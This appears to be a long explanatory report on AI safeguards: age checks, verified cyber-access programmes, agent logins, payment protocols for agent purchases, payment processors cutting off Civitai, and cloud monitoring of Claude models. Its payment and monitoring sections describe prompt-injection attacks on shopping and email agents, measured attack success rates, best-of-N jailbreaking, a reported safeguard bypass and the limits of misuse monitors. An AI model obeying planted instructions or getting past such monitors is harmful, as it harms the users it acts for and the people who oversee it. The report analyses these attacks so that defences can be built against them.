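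Picture quality makes a large difference too. The same prototype passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 on immigration-office photographs and 19.7% on border photographs, which officers take in a hurry with a webcam. For boys, the rate rose from 0.8% to 7.7%. A selfie in a dim bedroom may be closer in quality to a border photograph, but a commercial app can tell the user to move into the light, a step NIST's test did not include.

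NIST also left out repeated attempts, and makeup, masks and other ways of cheating. Repeated attempts could matter a lot because the software's error changes from photograph to photograph. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000, and the error varied by about two years even for the steadiest algorithms. If three attempts were independent, a 6.7% chance of passing would become 19%. The true figure is lower, since someone who looks young will look young in every photograph, but a vendor that allows several tries will pass more minors than the table shows. OpenAI does limit unsuccessful attempts.

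### The Discord breach

Adults turned away by a face check may appeal, and appeals can create a second collection of identity documents. On 3 October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced that an intruder had gained access to data held by an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord later said the breach may have exposed photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users, who had sent them to contest decisions about their age.

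The intruder may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff and limited billing details, such as the last four digits of a card. The attackers demanded a ransom and said they had data on 5.5 million users. Discord disputed their figures and refused to pay.

Discord named the support company as 5CA, a Dutch firm. 5CA replied that nobody had hacked its systems, that it had not handled government IDs for Discord, and that early findings pointed to human error. The attackers told reporters that they had used an outsourced support worker's account. Some of these claims may be compatible, because if a worker's login opens a support system hosted elsewhere, a thief can take the data without breaking into the employer's systems. Anyone whose passport leaked had given it to Discord and had not chosen any of these suppliers.

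A promise to delete images after an age check does little to protect people if they appeal by sending their ID through ordinary support messages. If only 1% of the 438,500 adults in the worked example emailed a photograph of their ID to complain, the support desk would hold more than 4,000 photographs. For its Persona checks, Anthropic avoids collecting the images again by having staff review appeals inside Persona's system without copying them, but Persona then has to keep the images long enough for staff to review them.

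In February 2026, security researchers reported that they had found some of Persona's source code openly readable on a server. Persona said that no personal data had leaked. The code described checks that go well beyond age, including screening people against watchlists. A company can buy an age check without buying the others, but a person who submits a passport has no good way to find out which checks the company bought.

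### Proving age without handing over a document

Critics object on privacy grounds that a law or policy meant to protect children makes adults give identity documents to companies they have never heard of. Discord's users had reason to agree. According to Yoti's *Age assurance the facts* (2025), the problem of checking age while preserving privacy "has been solved". Yoti sells these checks, so its assessment is generous, but the technical replies to the objection are worth considering.

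A vendor can protect users' privacy by deleting the photograph as soon as it has estimated the person's age. The estimate needs only one image and no record of who the person is. Software on the user's own phone could instead make the estimate and send only the result. The AI company would then have to trust a phone controlled by someone who may be a minor trying to pass as an adult. Attestation can help by showing that the phone is running the approved software, although it would exclude some older phones and wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

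Another response is to use a credential that reveals only an age bracket. An issuer checks the user's document once and sends a signed credential to an app on the user's phone. When a chatbot company asks, the app proves that the holder is over 18 without giving a name or birthday. Yoti's "over 18" credential, which Anthropic accepts, works roughly like this. Fewer companies handle the document, but at least one still has to see it, and some designs let the issuer learn where people use the credential. Someone could also pass the check with a borrowed phone unless the app checks the holder's face each time.

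For age, these replies mostly succeed. A company that only needs to know whether someone is an adult shouldn't collect a passport, and Anthropic's pass-or-fail answer from Yoti is better on this point than the birth date OpenAI may receive from Persona. OpenAI does have a use for the date, since it can move a teenager to the adult version on the right day. But a company that keeps only a "pass" can't later find out how many of its passes were wrong. It could still pay for a separate test with volunteers whose ages it knows, which seems a better way to find out than keeping everybody's documents.

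The replies don't apply to dangerous capabilities. A company that lets someone use a model to write attack software wants to know who that person is, partly so it can exclude them if they misuse the model.

### Verified access to hacking capabilities

Security professionals have legitimate reasons to do things that look criminal, such as writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Because refusing all such requests would hinder defenders and granting them all would help attackers, Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for people and organisations they have verified.

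Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
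| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, Anthropic also wants evidence of real security work. A testing firm can show an accreditation from a body such as CREST, or public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

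These checks make Anthropic dependent on more outsiders. A passport check shows that a person exists, and a CREST accreditation shows that another organisation once judged a firm competent, but neither shows what a particular employee intends to do. Anthropic relies on the applicant's own declaration for some conditions, including background checks on staff and strong login security. OpenAI asks organisations for similar declarations and makes them part of the contract. That helps it act against an applicant who lied, but it doesn't show that the declaration was true.

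PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels. It now has Blue and Red levels under the name Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check for individuals.

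Since 1 October 2026 individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that they use to log in. The key gives OpenAI proof of which model of key it is, and OpenAI rejects models that don't qualify. The key requirement protects against a criminal who avoids the passport check by stealing the password of someone who has passed it.

The programme has already had one known failure. OpenAI told some individual Blue users that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed their access. It apologised and asked them to apply again. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts affected or the nature of the fault. The removals suggest that the system had failed open, letting some people in without a valid check.

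Both companies keep control after approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt and can use zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic knows less about what these customers do, although it knows more about who they are.

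These programmes are meant to deter misuse and to let the developer cut someone off, and both seem worth having. A criminal who has shown a passport has more to lose, and someone whom Anthropic removes can't return just by opening a new email account. But no published figures show how many bad applicants the checks stop. Identity checks also can't satisfy every authority, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* pointed out about the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models.

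### Agents that use someone else's login

A person passes the identity check, but software often does the work afterwards. In OpenAI's cyber programme, an administrator approves a project, and a program with that project's key can then use the approved models, whether an employee, an AI agent or a thief is running it. The administrator can switch access off, though OpenAI says this can take about 15 minutes.

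Anthropic limits the damage from a stolen key by making keys expire. At the Defense level a key can last at most seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting keys at that level. It recommends that customers move to a system in which the cloud running a program confirms the program's identity and the program receives a short-lived credential.

Consumer agents raise the same problem with less supervision. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a free afternoon and email the dentist. With OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated permission, the agent's company sends the user to their email provider to log in, so the agent never sees the password. The provider shows the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading the calendar and sending mail. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that works like a limited, temporary key. The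 agent sends the token with each request, and the provider checks whether it covers that action.

Several parties can narrow or cancel this permission. The user can refuse it at the start or revoke it later in the provider's settings, an employer can block the agent on work accounts, and the provider can cancel the token. The agent's company can also request less access. However, the user can only choose from the options the provider offers. If the provider offers "send mail" but not "send mail to the dentist", an agent that needs to email the dentist gets permission to email anyone. Depending on the design, a token already in use may also keep working until it expires, even after the permission is cancelled.

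Many agents skip this process and operate a web browser in which the user has already logged in. The agent can then do almost anything the user can, and the website may not be able to tell them apart. It can't narrow the agent's permissions without narrowing the user's. The user can end the session by logging out, if they notice something is wrong. (Paying for things raises further questions of authorisation, which belong with the payment networks.)

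An attacker can misuse an agent even when the login works perfectly. For example, someone could send the user an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to forward the whole inbox. If the agent obeys, the provider receives a valid token from the right agent, acting for the right user, with permission to send mail. The provider can't tell from the identity check that a stranger wrote the instructions. Narrow permissions limit the damage, and asking the user to confirm unusual actions may prevent some of it, but the agent's developer is mostly responsible for making the model resist such instructions.

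In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do and trace an agent's actions back to a person. It listed OAuth among the existing standards that might be used. The paper proposed a project and invited comments, but it did not settle those questions or set binding rules. An email provider that wants to know whether the user or the agent sent a message still depends on the agent's company to identify its software honestly.

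## Payment networks and purchases by AI agents

When an AI agent buys something for someone, banks, card networks and merchants decide whether the payment goes through and who loses money if it was a mistake. They built their checks for human buyers. The agent's developer can make the model harder to fool, but it can't change those checks.

Payment companies also have a second kind of power, because they can refuse to handle an AI service's payments at all.

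### Who loses when a card payment goes wrong

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $300 coat online. The merchant's payment processor sends the request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card, which approves it. When the cardholder complains, the bank refunds them and can use the network's dispute process to take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. The merchant then loses both the coat and the $300. If the bank confirmed the buyer's identity at checkout, perhaps with a code sent to their phone, the network's rules often leave the loss with the bank instead. The network rarely pays for the fraud itself, but it writes the rules and can fine companies that break them.

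In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards. Under its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. The cardholder owes nothing for an online order that someone placed without permission using only the card's details. Regulation E separately protects debit-card users.

Both rules protect people much less when they have given someone permission to pay. In BankersOnline's *Bank Obligation/Liability Charges Under Reg E*, a banker described a customer who gave her daughter her card details to pay only legal fees. The daughter also used them to pay her boyfriend's bail. BankersOnline answered that the bank didn't have to refund the bail payment. The customer had given her daughter access, and under Regulation E that makes her responsible for the daughter's payments until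 she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulation Z has a similar rule for a credit card lent to a relative or coworker.

### When the buyer is software

The law firm Goodwin says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a debit payment made by an AI agent counts as authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. Goldberg and Lynham (2026) also warn in *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper for the banking trade group CBA, that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

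This reading is untested. Both regulations refer to a "person" who has or lacks authority, and software may not count as a person. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

Many disputes will involve an agent that followed its instructions but still bought something useless. The law firm Goodwin gives the example of a flight with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, calls such purchases "misauthorized" to distinguish them from theft.

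Agents can also trigger banks' fraud checks. A bank may look at the buyer's typing, screen activity and internet address, but an agent running in a data centre doesn't type and has a different address from the buyer. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the bank's system then tends to ask for a one-time code, which the agent can't receive, so the purchase fails. These failures inconvenience honest buyers and give payment companies a good reason to build something new.

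### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed permissions, or "mandates", to buy something. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's processor, to a "credential provider" (such as a digital wallet) that holds the user's card details, and sometimes to the payment network.

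Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits that the user approved in advance, and a closed one authorises a particular basket and payment. (Version 0.1 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, and many descriptions still use those names.)

AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the steps for a user who leaves the agent to shop alone:

1. The user asks for shoes. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, listing acceptable shoes and merchants, and an open Payment Mandate with a price ceiling.
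2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the user both drafts. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
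4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandates against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the basket against the Checkout Mandates, the processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket, and both return signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short string computed from the merchant's signed checkout. Changing even one digit of the price would produce a different hash, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket afterwards. If the user is present at checkout, they see the final basket and approve the closed mandates directly.

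According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can limit the amount, the payee, the payment date and the total spent over repeated purchases. In its sample data, an agent with a $200 ceiling makes a $199 payment. The open Checkout Mandate can also limit the items, in which case the basket must contain everything the user asked for and nothing else. If the mandate allows red or blue shoes plus one pair of socks, red shoes with socks would pass, but red shoes alone or both pairs of shoes with socks would fail.

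AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls it "infeasible" to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage. But the agent drafts those limits, so if it leaves one out, the user has to notice. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a checkout standard used with AP2, requires the session to fail if a mandate is missing. If the mandate is there but its list of limits is empty, AP2's software finds no violation and, in effect, lets the purchase through.

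### The other schemes, and what people use

Visa puts more of the burden on the agent's company. The company must register, confirm the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to Goodwin. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent also sends the merchant signed proof that Visa's network has approved it, information identifying the customer, and a signature over the payment details.

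Mastercard gives the agent a virtual card. The user can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. A signed record called Verifiable Intent shows what the user allowed, which helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent them. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's public rules have explicitly covered agent purchases since about April 2026, while Mastercard's public processing rules still don't mention them.

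OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. The model never sees the card number, so a manipulated agent can't leak it. But the token doesn't show whether the user wanted the items in that basket.

Mastercard has the clearest public launch. *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Mastercard launched its agent card on 17 September 2026 with the blockchain company Alchemy. Visa described its own product, Intelligent Commerce, as still being deployed that month, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). AP2 has a published specification and working sample code, but these are not evidence that shoppers use it. FBT Gibbons explains the OpenAI and Stripe token but gives no purchase figures.

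Demand for AI agents that shop fully independently seems low. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant make purchases that met conditions they had set without approving each one. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, still prompts the user to approve each purchase.

### A $200 limit and a pair of headphones

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to $200 and then goes to work. The agent visits an approved merchant's site, where hidden text steers it towards a $180 pair of headphones. The table shows how AP2's checks and the bank's checks apply to the purchase, assuming the user pays by debit card.

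| Check | Who runs it | Does it stop the headphones? | Who probably bears the loss if they get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the hidden text | Developer and agent's company | Sometimes | Buyer, who may have a claim against the agent's company |
| $200 ceiling | Credential provider, sometimes the network | No, they cost $180 | Buyer |
| Allowed merchants | Credential provider, sometimes the network, and merchant | No, the merchant is on the list | Buyer |
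| Allowed items | Merchant | Yes, if the mandate lists the shoes | Merchant, if it skipped the check |
| Signatures and hashes | Credential provider, processor and merchant | No, the agent signed correctly | Buyer |
| Approval of the final basket | User, on a trusted surface | Yes, if the user is there and reads it | Buyer, who approved it |
| Fraud screening | Bank that issued the card | Possibly, but it may block the shoes too | Buyer |

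The item limit is the only automatic check here that reliably catches the headphones, and the merchant runs it. The credential provider can't run it because the Payment Mandate it receives has the price and the payee but no list of goods. If the merchant planted the hidden text, it has an incentive to skip the check. A dispute would expose the skipped check, because whoever reviews the signed records has to compare the basket with the user's limits. AP2 supplies this evidence but leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

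The item limit is also awkward to use. It works from a list of product identifiers, but someone who delegates shoe shopping may not know which shoes they want. If a merchant can't tell whether a basket fits the request, it can ask the user to decide, but then the user has to do some of the shopping.

Paying by credit card would improve the buyer's chances. Under Regulation Z, a payment that someone initiates through fraud is unauthorised, so the buyer could argue that whoever hid the text defrauded them. The bank could reply that the agent initiated the payment and had permission to pay. A buyer who keeps the headphones would have an even weaker claim, because a use counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

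The buyer could instead refuse the headphones and dispute the charge, since Regulation Z lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. If the claim succeeds, Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. That would be fair if the merchant wrote the hidden text, but much less fair if a stranger put it in a product review. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's company by contract, but small ones usually can't.

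The networks' rules don't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its user's instructions. An agent company that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid Visa's fines, but the user can still sue it. Mastercard told Sataua that buyers would have the same protections as in any card purchase. When she asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and didn't name anyone.

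The buyer would be even worse off if the agent paid in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol, which AP2 also supports, settles these payments instantly and has no chargebacks.

### How agents behave when someone manipulates them

Researchers have tested the first check in the table, the agent's own resistance, several times. For *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 264 attacks on a simulated online shop. The attacks used only text that an ordinary customer or merchant could plant, such as in reviews and product details. The team tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 runs. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and the model.

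Attacks on the user succeeded about half the time, and the requested purchase usually still went through. A user who only checks that the right parcel arrived would therefore miss many of these attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents against common tricks of bad shopping sites: misleading pop-ups, items added to the cart and prices that changed during checkout. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell for personalised pop-ups every time under one set of instructions. Under the other set, it failed 27% of the tests with added items and 90% of those with changing prices. To pass, an agent has to notice the change and abandon the purchase.

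These are all older models. A September 2026 study included some newer ones and tested AP2 itself. The first published attack on AP2, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), had been a small demonstration on the earlier version. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran AP2's unmodified sample code with fictional users and a malicious merchant, using the small Google models that the samples specify.

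One attack got the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials. Another corrupted the basket in 56% of 50 trials, and the signatures remained valid. In a third, the merchant made a false claim about the products without giving the agent any instruction. The agent, running on the successor to the default model, then chose the more expensive product in 73% of 90 trials.

The false claim's success rate against other models was 23% to 73% across 17 Google models, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. So a model can learn to check such claims, but a bank or merchant can't choose which model a customer's agent uses.

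Google's consumer assistant refused the strongest version of the attack in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant read the same text on a web page. The researchers had improved the wording of their attacks over several rounds, so these rates apply to a determined attacker rather than a typical product page.

They also checked whether AP2's limits would have stopped manipulations that had worked on 27 models.

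| Result of the manipulation | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | List of allowed payees stopped all |
| Price raised above the displayed price | 534 | Ceiling set at the requested price stopped all |
| Extra item added, with the total unchanged | 597 | Ceiling stopped none |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | Tight ceiling stopped all, but a generous one let them through |

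The $200 limit on a $120 pair of shoes leaves room for an extra item. Louck and colleagues designed further checks that catch the extra item by comparing the basket with what the merchant displayed. But those checks stopped none of 68 baskets in which a false claim had swayed the agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its real price. For those cases, the researchers fall back on asking the user to confirm the extra spending, which works but gives up part of what the user wanted from an agent.

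### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures with them. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In early May 2025, Civitai banned some adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people to satisfy a payment company it didn't name.

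Despite the changes, Civitai announced on 20 May that its card processor would stop serving it on 23 May. An update two days later reported that the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning". Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explained that users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. Civitai had encouraged them to buy annual memberships before the cutoff. It promised cryptocurrency and bank-transfer payments within a week and expected to accept cards again the next month. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* also reported the loss of the processor.

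Civitai then banned all content depicting real people. It told users that the ban was a condition of continuing talks with new payment companies and had to be finished that week, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and celebrity images under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

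### Whether payment companies should have this power

The Civitai case shows why people might want payment companies to act against harmful AI tools. Within a month, the site removed a whole category of tools for making non-consensual images, without anyone having to win a lawsuit or pass a law. The people in those images had no contract with Civitai and little means of making it act. Payment processors also earn fees from each sale, so it is reasonable for them to refuse money from the sale of such tools.

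Critics object that this amounts to unaccountable regulation of lawful content. Civitai's processor wanted limits on some adult content as well as on images of real people, and much adult content is legal. Civitai's users didn't learn which company had made the demands, and they had no way to appeal. A website can replace most suppliers, but it would struggle to find a card processor that isn't bound by Visa's or Mastercard's rules.

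Enforcement can also be uneven. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*, a representative of the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, said that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses in the group's report while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard over its treatment of adult businesses.

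The case for letting payment companies refuse payments is strong for sexual images of real people who didn't consent, because the victims are identifiable and the harm doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It is much weaker for lawful adult content in general. Payment companies could address much of the objection to this power by publishing their rules, giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals, which would cost a large company little.

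Cutting off payments is a blunt safeguard, even where it is justified. A processor can see that someone bought Buzz but not what picture they made with it. It also can't stop people who had already downloaded a model from Civitai from using it, because they can run it on their own computers without paying anyone.

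## Watching for misuse when a model runs on another company's cloud

A cloud company that runs a model for its customers is much better placed than a payment processor to spot misuse, because every prompt and answer passes through its machines. The developer knows the model best but may see none of this traffic. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and its cloud partners several times changed the rules on who may look at it.

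### One model, several ways to buy it

A bank that wants to use Claude can open an account with Anthropic or go through a cloud company it already uses. The main cloud options are Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Agent Platform from Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock, the bank's software sends each prompt to AWS, which runs the model and returns the answer. The bank's lawyers and security staff have already approved AWS, so they have less to check.

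The cloud company that bills a customer doesn't always handle the customer's data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, AWS handles the data on Bedrock, and Google handles it on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock, on a second Google Cloud version, and in Microsoft Foundry. So two departments of one bank could both use Claude on AWS while different companies watch them for misuse.

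Since 2 December customers can also run Claude inside their own data centres through AWS, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). (Renting raw computing power to run a model of one's own raises different problems.)

### Attacks that only show up across many requests

Anthropic screens each request with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block prompts or answers that look dangerous. These classifiers can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

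If an attacker sends 300 variations of a prompt from one account, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one works. A monitor can detect the repetition only if it keeps the prompts after checking them.

Stolen login details cause a similar problem, because a thief using a bank's access key can send requests that look ordinary individually. Other attacks run across many sessions. Anthropic has described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

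The argument for storing traffic is sound, but Anthropic has supported it with examples, not figures for how many attacks the stored traffic catches that the classifiers miss. It also hasn't justified its 30-day storage period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic says detection needs storage for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue that this means 30 days.

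Some detection might also work without the full text. For one of its own models, Google Cloud turns prompts into "anonymized shingles", though it also keeps the full logs. Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of text, which software can compare to find near-copies. Comparing shingles should work well against best-of-N jailbreaking, but it would do little against a campaign whose steps look nothing like one another.

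### Amazon's boundary before and after 9 June

Until June 2026, AWS promised Bedrock customers that their prompts stayed with AWS and that nobody read them. In the April version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS said it did not store prompts or answers or share them with model developers. It ran classifiers over the traffic and could send developers anonymised statistics on the results. Anthropic might therefore have learned that harmful requests to Claude were rising on Bedrock, but not what anyone had asked. If the classifiers found a likely violation, AWS could email the customer for an explanation and suspend them if they didn't reply.

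Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with different terms. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days' data retention for both models on every platform.

To use the two models on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic. AWS told customers in its launch post that Anthropic required human review as well as retention. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed no other setting that worked with the two models. The terms for older Claude models did not change.

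AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 from customers who hadn't turned the setting on. This prevented customers from sharing data by accident and kept unmonitored traffic from reaching the model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had suspended Fable and Mythos for all users. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude and is a major investor in Anthropic, had tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

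On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon also called Trump administration officials. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

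At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock too.

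Checking the passports of Anthropic's own subscribers would not have been enough to exclude only foreign nationals. On Bedrock, Anthropic deals with AWS, and AWS deals with a company. Only that company knows which of its employees use the model, and if it has built Fable 5 into a product, it may not know its users' nationalities. Anthropic would also have needed thousands of organisations to check their own users that same evening and report honestly.

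The two sides still disagree about whether the weakness justified the order. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and argued that it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

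On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument, although it ran the comparison itself and the government has not published its reasoning. Amazon was right to report a weakness in a model it was selling to its customers. But the companies and the government had not agreed beforehand how serious a weakness would justify withdrawing a model. The government then chose a restriction by nationality, which nobody in the supply chain could apply. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much capability a bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

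The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. For AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible", so customers on those platforms may have waited longer.

Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding.

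Some Bedrock customers had turned on data sharing for their whole account during the three days so they could use the model, and the permission stayed in effect after the suspension. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* advised them to restore their old settings.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced a scheme meant to keep the monitoring without keeping customers' data. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company said that it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, as well as AWS, Google and Microsoft. With all its options turned on, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works like this:

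1. An employee or agent sends a prompt, and the usual classifiers check the request on its own.
2. The prompt and answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials.
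4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through a software connection.
5. The team looks into the alert and decides what to do. No one at Anthropic reads the conversation.

(Anthropic calls the alert a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the structured safety arguments that engineers call by the same name.)

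Europa Press reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), that the first customers had access to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A day later, Pogorelec (2026) described it in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* as a public beta for eligible organisations. The scheme covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the detection, and the data never leaves its environment.

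Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. They also lose some features. On Anthropic's own platform, for instance, they can't submit new batches of requests for later processing.

Anthropic describes the scheme as zero data retention, which is true of Anthropic but not of the customer, who has to keep a copy. Popular AI (2026) made this objection in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* in August, when the first reports of the plan came out. The scheme satisfies a company that worries about Anthropic's staff reading its files, but not one that wants no record to exist, perhaps because a thief or a court could obtain it.

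In its documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even under a zero-retention arrangement, and states no exception for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This seems to conflict with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy, and a customer's lawyers would want the contract to settle which applies.

Anthropic also weakened its own argument that it needed stored traffic to detect the most sophisticated misuse. From September, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready, and some of its largest customers did so for months. The classifiers still checked each request, and a large bank is probably a lower risk than an unknown start-up. Even so, Anthropic seems to have decided that it could tolerate the gap for customers who were important enough.

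### AWS becomes the reviewer

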